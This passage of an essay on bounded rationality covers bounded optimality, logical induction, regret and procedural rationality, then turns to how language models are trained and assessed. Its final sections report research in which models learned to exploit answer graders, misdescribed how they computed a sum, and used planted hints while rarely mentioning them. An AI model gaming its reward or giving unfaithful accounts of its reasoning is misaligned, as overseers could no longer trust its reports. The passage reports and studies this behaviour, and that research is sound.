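| 1 second | 95% | 9.1 | 45% | 4.1 |
| 2 seconds | 96% | 8.8 | 64% | 5.6 |
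| 4 seconds | 96% | 8.0 | 74% | 5.8 |

The two-second method is best for the mixture but not for either kind of letter alone. If the machine could identify typed letters instantly, it would spend one second on them and four on the others, for an average of 7.45 instead of 7.2. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.6 seconds, the time that would cancel out the gain of 0.25. Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning about how to reason "metareasoning".

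The machine's designer can work out once whether it should check each letter, then build the check in or leave it out, so the machine doesn't have to compute this itself. Lieder and Griffiths give a similar answer for people. They think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies for most of our decisions, so we can use a simple rule without first working out that it is the best one. They admit that these processes are limited too, so our rules are unlikely to be perfect.

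Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately. A person faces only the first few problems in the series, because she has no real control over her thinking beyond that. At each level, the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility, which may be to do nothing. We don't need to solve the whole series to say whether she chose the right amount to save, or whether she made that choice in the right way.

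These replies work if bounded optimality is a standard for judging agents, since an agent can run the best program even if nobody knows it is the best. They are less helpful to someone who has to find the program. Russell and Subramanian prove which program is best for simple sorting machines, but they don't claim to know which of the 2^67,108,864 programs plays the best chess. Some program is sure to meet the standard, but we may not be able to find it, or to recognise it if we do.

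### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

An observer who is free to choose the costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. With the original figures for the sorting machine, the four-second method is best if a second costs less than 0.25, the two-second method is best between 0.25 and 1, and the one-second method is best above 1. Lieder and Griffiths's fifth step seems to invite choosing costs to fit the behaviour, since it allows researchers to revise their assumptions when people don't behave as predicted.

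The remedy is to keep the cost of a second the same from one test to the next. If an agent uses the two-second method when a correct answer is worth 10, a second costs it between 0.25 and 1. If we double the value of a correct answer to 20, the one-second method is best only if a second costs more than 2. So if the agent switches to that method, no fixed cost can explain both choices. The same reasoning applies to Mira, whose purchases of apples and pears no single utility function could explain. If the agent instead switches to the four-second method, we learn that a second costs it no more than 0.5, and we can use that to predict its choice in the next test.

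Lieder and Griffiths also allow an analysis to conclude that people fall well short of the best strategy, if researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model people's limits from the evidence. The dots experiment is an example. The objection therefore applies to an explanation that fits the costs to a single pattern of behaviour, but not to one that measures the costs separately or uses the same costs for several tasks.

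### When the environment changes

The best program for one environment may do badly in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares decision-making strategies to the ways birds catch insects. In a meadow where insects cover the plants but few are flying, a bird does better picking them off the leaves than chasing them through the air, but elsewhere the reverse may be true.

A sorting machine that handles only typed letters should use the one-second method, for a net value of 9.1. If someone moves it to an office where all the letters are handwritten, the same method gets only 4.1, while a different method would get 5.8. Some apparent human biases may have a similar explanation. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people's strategies often suit an environment unlike the tasks that experimenters give them.

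Russell and Subramanian's definition partly answers this objection, because it can average over many environments. If the machine might end up in either office, the best program may keep track of its mistakes and change its method when there are too many. Lieder and Griffiths point out that having a separate strategy for every situation would take too many resources, so they ask what is best given a person's limited information about her environment.

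However, someone still has to specify which environments are possible and how likely each one is. A program can have the best average performance and still fail badly in a rare environment, or in one that the designer left out. An agent is therefore bounded-optimal only relative to a given set of environments and their probabilities.

### Trained networks

For a trained neural network, the machine is everything that training leaves fixed, including the chips and the layout of the network. The program is a particular setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. What we count as fixed matters because a network may have the best possible weights for its layout even though another layout would do much better on the same chips.

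The environment could be the tasks the network is trained on or the tasks people give it afterwards. The utility function could be the score its developers use in training or a measure of what its users want. A network that is close to bounded-optimal by its training score could still serve its users badly.

Training resembles a search for the bounded-optimal program because it repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in ways that tend to improve its average score. Lieder and Griffiths give evolution and learning the same role in people. But training tries only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings, and it can end at one that no small change would improve even though a very different setting would be better. A high score after training is therefore evidence that the program is good, but not that it is the best the machine could run.

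Training may also take no account of how much computation a model uses. Many networks do roughly the same amount of computation for every word they produce, and their designers set that amount. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can do more computation on some questions than on others. If its training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise length, the program with the best training score is the one that would be best if time didn't matter. For the sorting machine, that program uses the four-second method even on typed letters, which it could read almost as well in one second.

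To test whether a model spends its reasoning where it is useful, an experimenter can stop it after different amounts of reasoning and record how often it answers correctly. Doing this for each type of question gives the same kind of figures as we have for each type of letter. The model uses its effort well if it continues reasoning as long as the improvement in its answers is worth more than the extra computation.

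A model that reasons longer about harder questions doesn't necessarily make the best use of its computation. Suppose some letters are nearly illegible, and every method sorts only 10 per cent of them correctly. These are the hardest letters, but the machine should spend the least time on them, since the net value of sorting one falls from 0.6 after one second to −0.6 after four. Likewise, a model wastes effort if it reasons longest about questions it will get wrong anyway.

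Spending the same effort on every question is also not always a mistake. If the sorting machine needs a second to tell typed letters from handwritten ones, it does best to spend two seconds on each letter without checking which kind it is. Before we call a model wasteful for reasoning at length about an easy question, we need to know how much computation it would have needed to recognise that the question was easy.

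## Resisting exploitation in the long run

The probability axioms require credence 1 in the true value of each digit of π, so someone who has not worked out a distant digit can have coherent credences about it only by luck. Yet a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit seems far better than a credence of 0.9 that the digit is a 7. Someone who has credence 0.9 that each new digit is a 7 will keep losing bets, and a reasonable person would learn from those losses. Some standards therefore allow an agent to be incoherent today but require it to stop making mistakes that others could exploit forever.

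### Prices for mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a credence of 0.1 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 10 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day and sees theorems as a slow but reliable process proves them.

A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. On any given day, many sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so we calculate the value of the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values never fall below some fixed amount, such as −$100, but have no upper limit.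 Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is proved, he makes 50 cents on each new share, and he has risked only what he spent before the proof. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "A or B" is a theorem, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

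The criterion is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, since it rules out only unlimited gains, and only by traders with limited computing power.

### Distant digits of π

Suppose that each day the reasoner prices a new sentence, "this digit is a 7", about a digit too distant to compute in time, and always sets the price at 8 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a share is worth 10 cents on average. But a trader who bought a share every day might hold thousands of shares in unsettled digits. If none of those digits were a 7, he would lose everything he had spent on them, with no limit on the amount.

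A more careful trader starts with $1. He spends 2 per cent of his money on shares in one digit, waits for the proof that settles it, and then does the same again. At 8 cents a share, his money grows by 23 per cent if the digit is a 7 and shrinks by 2 per cent if it isn't. Ten digits that include one 7 multiply his money by

1.23 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 1.026.

After a thousand digits, a hundred of them 7s, he has about $12. His money keeps growing without limit and he can never lose more than his original dollar, so he exploits the prices. At 10 cents a share, the same strategy would multiply his money by about 0.984 every ten digits, and he would slowly lose it.

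If the price stayed at 12 cents, a similar trader could profit by selling. The criterion therefore forces the price of each new sentence towards 10 cents. It allows errors on any particular day, but errors larger than a given size, such as a tenth of a cent, must eventually stop.

This argument assumes that the digits are unpredictable. The careful trader bets on only some of them, so 7s must also make up a tenth of the digits it bets on. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom if the frequency is the same in every infinite selection that an efficient rule could make, even a rule that uses the prices. The digits of π appear to be pseudorandom in this sense, but nobody has proved it.

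Similar arguments show that the price of each sentence must settle down, or a trader could keep buying low and selling high, and that the prices must be coherent in the limit. Prices must also come to reflect patterns before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. The reasoner will eventually be nearly certain that the next output is one of these three, long before it could run the program to check. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

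### How to find such prices

There are infinitely many efficient traders, so it isn't obvious that any prices satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them:

- List the efficient traders, and scale down any trade that could take a trader over a fixed budget.
- Combine them into one large trader. Another trader joins each day, and later ones get less weight, so the combined trader's possible losses are limited. If any single trader could exploit the prices, the combined one could too.
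- Each day, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half as much again on each later day. Its total gain never reaches $1, so neither it nor any trader within it exploits the prices.

The last step works only if small changes in price lead to small changes in what traders buy. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If he must reduce his purchases gradually as the price rises, then at some price he doesn't trade. For sentences of this kind, the price ends up so close to 50 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on.

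The algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one set after another, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They set out only to make the prices computable and hard to exploit, but ten other properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner also followed from their criterion. This is some evidence that the criterion captures an important part of good reasoning.

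### From credences to choices

Credences that satisfy this criterion can still lead to bad decisions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, discusses an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Suppose the agent is convinced that it would get nothing by taking the $10, so it takes the $5. A trader who knows better could bet that the agent will receive $10 if it takes the $10. But as a commenter on Garrabrant's post explains, such a bet is void if the agent takes the $5. Nobody can profit by correcting the mistake, so it can last forever.

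Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for choices. In each round t, an agent picks one of several options, estimates that it will get a reward eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

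- It doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of eₜ − rₜ may be positive for a while, but any positive excess must shrink to zero.
- It tests hypotheses that promise more than it expects. If hₜ is greater than eₜ in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have followed the hypothesis in some set of test rounds, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

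Suppose an agent chooses in each round between a sure 0.05 and a bet that pays 1 if a new distant digit is a 7. If it always takes the sure 0.05 and estimates 0.05, it never overestimates. But one hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.09, and the agent has to test it. The tests pay 0.1 on average, so the sum of rₜ − hₜ rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must estimate at least 0.09 in all but finitely many rounds. Other hypotheses promise 0.099, 0.0999 and so on, which push its estimate up to 0.1 in the limit. Since it must not overestimate, it must also earn 0.1 on average, which requires taking the bet in almost every round.

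If a hypothesis predicted a reward of 0.5 for the sure option, the actual reward would fall short by 0.45 in every test. The agent may reject the hypothesis, but has to keep testing it occasionally. These tests can become rare enough that they barely reduce the agent's average reward. The agent that took the $5 fails this standard because it never tested the hypothesis that recommended taking the $10.

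Promises prevent a problem that arises when an agent simply follows whichever policy has earned the most. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that amount. If it tested "take the largest number" only on lists of small numbers, that policy would appear worse than a poor policy tested on lists of larger numbers. But a hypothesis that promises the largest number on each list keeps its promise every time, so the agent can't reject it.

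Oesterheld and colleagues prove several results about these agents:

- An agent can meet the standard by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the balance of its account. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small regular allowance ensures that they still get tested occasionally.
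- The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise one of them could predict its choice, recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent would never test it.
- If an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent earns at least that much on average in the limit. The same is true of the average reward from a pseudorandom option. In the limit, nobody can keep taking money from an agent that could have walked away with more.
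- Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does. They can also settle into many other patterns, so the standard doesn't determine how they will treat each other.

The standard is based only on the reward in the current round. It could require an agent to drink from an unlabelled bottle to test a hypothesis that predicts a high reward for doing so, regardless of the effect on the agent's later rewards.

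### Regret

Regret is a standard that gives a number after any finite period. It is the average amount per round by which an agent falls short of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

regret = (total reward of the best rule − total reward of the agent) / number of rounds.

Suppose 103 of 1,000 digits are 7s. Always betting earns 103, and always taking the sure 0.05 earns 50. An agent that takes the sure option for 200 rounds and then bets on the other 800 digits, 82 of which are 7s, earns 10 + 82 = 92. Its regret is (103 − 92)/1,000 = 0.011.

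Some methods guarantee low regret. In a standard one, the agent gives each rule a weight, raises the weights of rules that do well, and follows a rule picked at random in proportion to its weight. If the agent learns what payoff every option would have given, and the payoffs don't depend on its random picks, then with N rules and T rounds its expected regret can be kept to at most √(ln N / 2T). After 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.019 for two rules and only 0.083 for a million.

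However, regret depends on what the agent would have earned from options it didn't take, which can be misleading when the payoffs depend on a prediction of its choice. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 if it picks the second. An agent that doesn't randomise does best by always taking the first option, but its regret is then 0.5 per round, because the second would have paid 1 each time. Taking the second option in half the rounds would halve its regret, but also its earnings. Oesterheld and colleagues' standard uses only rewards the agent actually received, so it favours the first option.

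Randomising can remove the regret in this case, but not the underlying problem. In another of their examples, the first option pays 0.75 and the second 1 if the agent is certain to take the first, and both pay 0.25 if it is certain to take the second. Always taking the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, while always taking the second earns 0.25 and has no regret. This is a good reason not to define rationality as low regret. The problem matters less for bets on digits or the weather, where the payoffs don't depend on predictions of the agent's choice.

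### Any behaviour for any finite time

The main objection to the other two standards is that they constrain an agent only in the limit. A reasoner could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 5 cents for a million years. Traders could win only a finite amount in that time, so the reasoner would still satisfy the logical induction criterion if its later prices were good enough.

There is also no general way to calculate how long we have to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. With such a program we could determine whether any sentence was a theorem, by waiting until either it was proved or its price missed a deadline, and this is known to be impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 research agenda, similarly reports no effective estimates in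 the theory for how much computation a reasoner will need for particular tasks.

The wait can be very long in the auction. In one version, the hypothesis in place i on the list gets an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis promises the sure 0.05. If the hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit is tenth, it needs 83 rounds to save enough to outbid the first, and if it is hundredth, it needs more than 10²¹⁶. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would reduce this to about 63,000 rounds, but it would also weaken the guarantee against overestimation, raising the limit on the agent's average overestimation over the first 1,000 rounds from about 0.012 to 0.10.

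Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. This concession lets them describe how to build such an agent, whereas finding a bounded-optimal program is generally hard. They also argue that no theory could specify the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. These points are a fair defence of their standard as an account of learning, but they do not help us judge an agent after a thousand decisions.

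### Trained networks

These guarantees don't carry over to a trained network. A network with fixed weights that gives every distant digit an 8 per cent chance of being a 7 will keep doing so unless it can learn from results shown to it, and the careful trader can exploit it. Ordinary training also doesn't eventually try every efficient trader or hypothesis. The usual regret guarantees for training methods that make small adjustments assume that there are no poor solutions to get stuck in, which isn't true of large networks.

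We can still measure how well a network does. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reports experiments in which language models made repeated decisions and learned after each round what reward each option would have given. In many but not all of the problems, their total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so their average regret was falling. A finite experiment can't show that it would have kept falling.

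An experimenter can also test for exploitation by choosing a trader in advance and letting him bet against the network's credences. If 8 per cent were the correct chance for each digit, the careful trader would have at most a one in twelve chance of ever turning his $1 into $12, so reaching $12 would be some evidence that the network's credences were wrong. It would be much weaker evidence if the experimenter tried a hundred traders and reported only the richest, because one of them could easily have been lucky.

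## Judging the process of reasoning

Procedural rationality is the quality of the process by which an agent decides what to believe or do. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon contrasted it with substantive rationality, which depends only on whether behaviour suits the agent's goals in the circumstances. Suppose someone wants the cheapest diet with enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Her choice is substantively rational if it is the cheapest such diet, even if she picked it at random, but it is procedurally rational only if she found it by a sensible method.

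Simon drew this contrast for behaviour, but it also applies to belief. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes the question of what we should believe from the question of how we should determine what to believe.

The truth of a conclusion does not show whether the reasoning behind it was good. Nina adds 48, 37 and 26. She forgets to carry a ten and gets 75 for the first two numbers, then carries one ten too many and gets 111 for all three, which is right only because her mistakes cancelled out. Omar reads in the official timetable that his train leaves at 9.40 and concludes that he can have breakfast first. He reasoned well, but his belief is false because the timetable has a misprint and the train leaves at 9.10.

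Simon's requirement of appropriate deliberation fits both cases, but it doesn't tell us what makes deliberation appropriate.

### Requirements on states or on processes

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that the requirements of rationality govern processes, not states. A requirement on states rules out certain combinations of attitudes. For example, you shouldn't believe that a horse will win while also believing you have no good evidence that it will. You could comply by giving up your belief about the horse, but also by talking yourself into thinking your evidence is good. A requirement on processes specifies which belief to change. If you believe your evidence is poor, you should stop believing that the horse will win. Kolodny thinks only requirements of this kind can guide deliberation.

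It could tell the agent with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain to revise whichever credence it considers less well supported.

But such requirements concern conflicts between a person's attitudes and her own view of her evidence, and Nina has no such conflict. She thinks her working supports 111, and she believes the answer is 111. She therefore violates these requirements no more than Omar does, so we need something else to explain what she did wrong.

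Fink questions whether there are any requirements on the process of reasoning. In *Are There Process-Requirements of Rationality?*, he considers defining them either by what it takes to satisfy them or by what they require us to do. He argues that the first definition does not clearly separate them from requirements on mental states, and that under the second, there are none. A related dispute is whether someone who has started to think through a conflict in her beliefs, but has not yet resolved it, deserves credit for starting. *An Analysis of Fink's Argument in Favour of Normative Process-Requirements* argues that we can credit her for any new mental states her thinking has produced, and that if it has produced none, she has earned no credit. Even if this is right, we can still compare how well people reason when they reach the same conclusion.

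### How often the method works

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People who carry digits incorrectly usually get the wrong answer, so Nina's belief is unjustified. Official timetables are usually right, so Omar's belief is justified. Goldman judges reasoning from existing beliefs by how often it leads to true conclusions when those beliefs are true, so the misprint doesn't count against Omar's inference.

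Thorstad (2023) points out in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that a method's performance in a single case is largely luck, which is a good reason to judge it over many cases. But any piece of reasoning is an instance of many methods. Nina was adding on paper, which people usually do correctly. She was also adding while mishandling the carrying, which usually goes wrong. And she was leaving out a ten and then putting in an extra ten, which gives the right answer every time. Reliabilists have to specify which of these methods they are judging. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had not solved it.

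We can make some progress by asking what Nina would do with other numbers. Suppose she never carries in the first addition and always carries one ten too many in the second. Given 41, 37 and 26, she would get 78, which is correct because there was nothing to carry, and then 114 instead of 104. Her errors cancel only for some sums. However, the reliability of her method depends on which sums we try, and we still have to decide that.

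Reliability, like bounded optimality, depends on the environment. If Omar moved to a town where half the timetables had misprints, his habit of trusting them would become unreliable, though he would be thinking as before. Thorstad accepts this for heuristics, or quick rules of thumb. He asks in which environments a heuristic is a rational strategy, not whether it is rational in general.

### When inquiry and belief come apart

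A reliable method can be wasteful. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Thorstad describes Gertrude, a security manager with seventeen hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. The first hour gives her extremely convincing evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen. Although her belief is well supported, she wasted two working days on further inquiry.

A good inquiry can also lead to a poorly supported belief. Suppose Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts that come to mind all favour Mainz, so he stops there and concludes that it does, but the rest of what he knows favours Lübeck. Stopping was sensible, given how little the question mattered, but his total evidence does not support his conclusion.

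On Simon's definition, whether behaviour is rational depends on the deliberation behind it. If we extend this to belief, Gertrude's belief is irrational and Loeb's is rational. Thorstad calls this the indirect interpretation and rejects it because it would require giving up either plausible rules about belief or plausible rules about inquiry. He prefers to judge belief and inquiry separately, as he did with the hotel search and the booking. On his view, Gertrude inquired badly but believes rationally, while Loeb inquired well but believes irrationally.

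Thorstad thinks that for limited agents, judging the inquiry is usually more informative than judging the resulting belief. His first reason is that most of our limits affect what we can work out, not what we can believe. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, almost anyone could have believed it, but hardly anyone could have found a proof. A theory that demands logical omniscience would have required people to believe the theorem, but no sensible theory of inquiry would have required them to prove it.

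His other reason is that criticising a belief can give the wrong impression of the person who holds it. When experimenters ask people to imagine a $1,500 car repair, those short of money do worse on an unrelated reasoning task, while the well-off do not. Thorstad's explanation is that people who couldn't easily pay are still thinking about the car, which is the sensible thing to think about. His example is Fatima, a working mother with overdue bills and no money for heating. She picks a familiar brand of beans without working out the price by weight, and wrongly judges it the better value. Getting this right would have taken her attention away from the heating.

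In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)*, a summary of his book, Thorstad says that in such cases he blames the attitude and not the agent. That seems to treat Fatima fairly. But someone who wants her advice about beans needs to know that her belief is poorly supported, however good her reasons for not checking it. Which judgement matters more depends on whether we are assessing Fatima or deciding whether to rely on her belief.

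### Thorstad's theory of inquiry

Thorstad's own standard for inquiry is consequentialist. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, an inquiry is right if no alternative has better expected consequences, given the agent's total evidence. It is rational if it is right and the agent pursues it for the reasons that make it right. Good consequences include knowledge and understanding as well as health and wealth. Like bounded optimality, the theory accounts for the agent's limits, but it applies to each act of inquiry as well as general methods.

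Omar meets this standard because his evidence gave him strong reason to trust the timetable. Under the theory, Nina's decision to add quickly can also be rational if little depended on the sum, even though the step where she dropped a ten was faulty.

*Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* summarises Thorstad's three arguments for the theory. The first is that the theory meets some minimal conditions. A theory of bounded rationality should explain how to trade one use of our time against another, and why we should think harder when more is at stake. It should also distinguish harmful stereotypes from harmless shortcuts. Someone who assumes that a tree in his home town is a pine may be using the same kind of rule as someone who assumes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. On Thorstad's theory, the second assumption is objectionable because it risks harm.

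He also argues that the theory explains other norms that philosophers already accept. For example, we shouldn't fill our memories with trivia, because storing it takes effort and makes useful facts harder to find. The theory also indicates how far a person has to work out the logical consequences of her beliefs. A chess player, for instance, should follow a line of play for as long as the expected improvement in her move is worth the time.

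His last argument is that some apparent biases are rational according to the theory. Suppose you estimate George Washington's year of birth by starting from 1776, when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and adjusting. He was born in 1732, so your starting point is 44 years off. If each fact you recall halves the error, it falls to 22 years, then 11, then 5.5. The next fact would reduce the error by less than three years, so you might sensibly stop. Your estimate would be too close to 1776, as psychologists find such estimates usually are, but only because you stopped when further effort wasn't worthwhile.

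Thorstad gives a similar defence of a common mistake in the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and participants must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. Outside the laboratory, checking this way often makes sense. To find out whether a mushroom dish made a few of a thousand diners ill, you would ask the people who ate it how they feel and ask the sick what they ate. Asking healthy diners what they ate corresponds to turning over the 7, and most of them would tell you nothing useful.

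The arguments about biases show that some errors can come from good methods. But Thorstad's own definition of rationality requires that people use their methods for good reasons, and the arguments don't show that the people in the experiments did.

### Three critics

In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the exchanges that follow it, three philosophers respond to the book. Alexandra Peláez argues that inquiry has standards of its own, apart from whether it is worth the trouble. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but someone who does it can still weigh the evidence well or badly. Thorstad replies that inquiry may well have internal standards, but that we can't yet conclude from this how anyone ought to inquire. He can keep his theory with this reply, but teachers use Peláez's standards when they mark a proof. Her standards are also easier to apply than his, because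 we don't need to know what else the student could have done with her time.

Z Quanbeck objects that the theory is too demanding to defend ordinary reasoners. If only the best inquiry is rational, people inquire irrationally when they read celebrity gossip instead of learning how to help others, however cleverly they do it. Quanbeck suggests recognising several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be good at finding the truth or at serving the person's own goals even if it was not the best use of her time. Thorstad doubts that this would make rationality less demanding, since someone trying to learn as much as possible would have to read philosophy even while brushing his teeth. He suggests treating rationality as a matter of degree instead. That would help with comparing imperfect agents, but it weakens the defence of common biases, because showing that a method is fairly good doesn't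 show that it is fully rational.

Jeremy Shipley accepts that only evidence can justify a belief, but thinks practical concerns can affect how much evidence is enough. On this view, Omar might need to check a second source if he would lose his job by missing the train, but not if another train leaves ten minutes later. Thorstad says his theory of inquiry is compatible with this view. He keeps it separate from any theory of belief, so it doesn't settle the question either way.

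### How good inquiry leaves beliefs incoherent

Good methods of reasoning can leave someone with conflicting beliefs, just as a simple rule can give the professor cyclic preferences. One cause, according to Thorstad's *Accuracy and Coherence*, is that people do better with several methods, each suited to different questions, than with one method for everything. Different methods can give conflicting answers to closely related questions.

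Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7. Lena uses a weather app to judge whether it will rain on her walk home, and gets 0.65. She uses her memory of similar afternoons to judge whether her washing will stay dry, and gets 0.3. The washing will stay dry if and only if it doesn't rain, so her credences should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.95. If she had instead treated every such question as even odds, her credences would have been coherent at 0.5 each, but both would have been 0.2 away from the true chance. Her two methods leave her slightly incoherent but much more accurate than the even-odds rule would.

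She could do better still by noticing that the questions are connected, but looking for connections takes effort. Rizzo and Whitman point out in *Rationality as a Process* (2018) that someone with just twenty beliefs has 190 pairs to check. Three beliefs can conflict even if any two of them are consistent, so larger groups need checking too, and twenty beliefs form over a million groups of two or more.

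Rizzo and Whitman therefore suggest judging people by how they respond to their inconsistencies rather than by whether they have any. They draw on the economist Philip Wicksteed, who described a man lying awake with cold for half the night because he won't reach for a blanket, though he will if it gets cold enough. Wicksteed thought people generally correct their inconsistencies when these cause enough trouble.

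Gary Becker and Yona Rubinstein found some evidence for this in Israel, where they studied the effect of suicide bombings on bus travel. After the attacks, people who bought daily tickets travelled less, but holders of monthly tickets did not. Becker and Rubinstein argue that frequent passengers had more to lose from exaggerated fear, so they made more effort to overcome it. But monthly passengers had already paid, and may have had no other way to get to work, so the finding is only weak evidence that they reasoned their fear away.

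### What counts as a language model's process

A language model's "process" could mean several things. It could mean a forward pass, which is a single run of the network that produces the next word or fragment of a word. It could mean a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes over many forward passes on the way to an answer. If the model can search the web or run code, the process might also include what the tools return. Or it could mean the training that made the model respond as it does.

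The verdict on a model's reasoning can depend on which process is assessed, which is another form of the generality problem. Suppose a model makes a mistake in its written working but runs a program that corrects it before answering. The whole run was good even though the written steps were bad. If a model gives the capital of France without any working, its training may be the only process worth assessing.

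A forward pass is the hardest of these to interpret, because researchers can record every number in it without knowing what the numbers represent. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it wrongly described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

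### Marking the steps or the answer

Developers can train a model by rewarding right answers or by rewarding good steps. Rewarding right answers also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on primary school mathematics. Both led to similar numbers of right answers, but models that learned only from answers more often reached them through faulty steps. The best methods reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

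Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. They used the labels to train a second model that estimates the chance that each step is correct. Multiplying these chances gives a score for the whole solution, so ten steps that are each 95 per cent likely to be correct score about 0.6. They then generated many solutions to each problem and picked the one with the highest score. This gave the right answer to 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent when the scoring model had learned only from final answers.

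Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers also tried estimating a step's quality by having the model continue from it many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. This method still grades by results, so a mistake can look like a good step if the model often makes a second mistake that cancels it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that graders trained on these labels performed worse than graders trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

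Grading models by their final answers nevertheless produced some of the largest gains in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model rewarded for correct final answers and for following a required format. During training, its score on a 2024 competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The company had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step or check one automatically, and the model could learn to exploit the grader.

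Models that scored well on final answers did not always give good arguments. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. When experts marked the reasoning, most models scored below 5 per cent, and the best scored about a quarter of the marks. By July 2025, however, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each proved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described a model that was trained to find faults in proofs, including its own, and achieved similar results.

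A mathematician who checks a model's proof line by line can be confident that the theorem is true. But the model may have found the idea in a way that the proof does not mention, just as human mathematicians leave failed attempts out of their papers. Checking the steps therefore assesses the model's reasoning only if the model relied on the argument in the proof.

### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

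Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In a common test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The clues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. They reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a clue, and only one mentioned the clue.

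Those models had not learned to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to two models that had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained models on tasks where a planted clue pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to follow the clue more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

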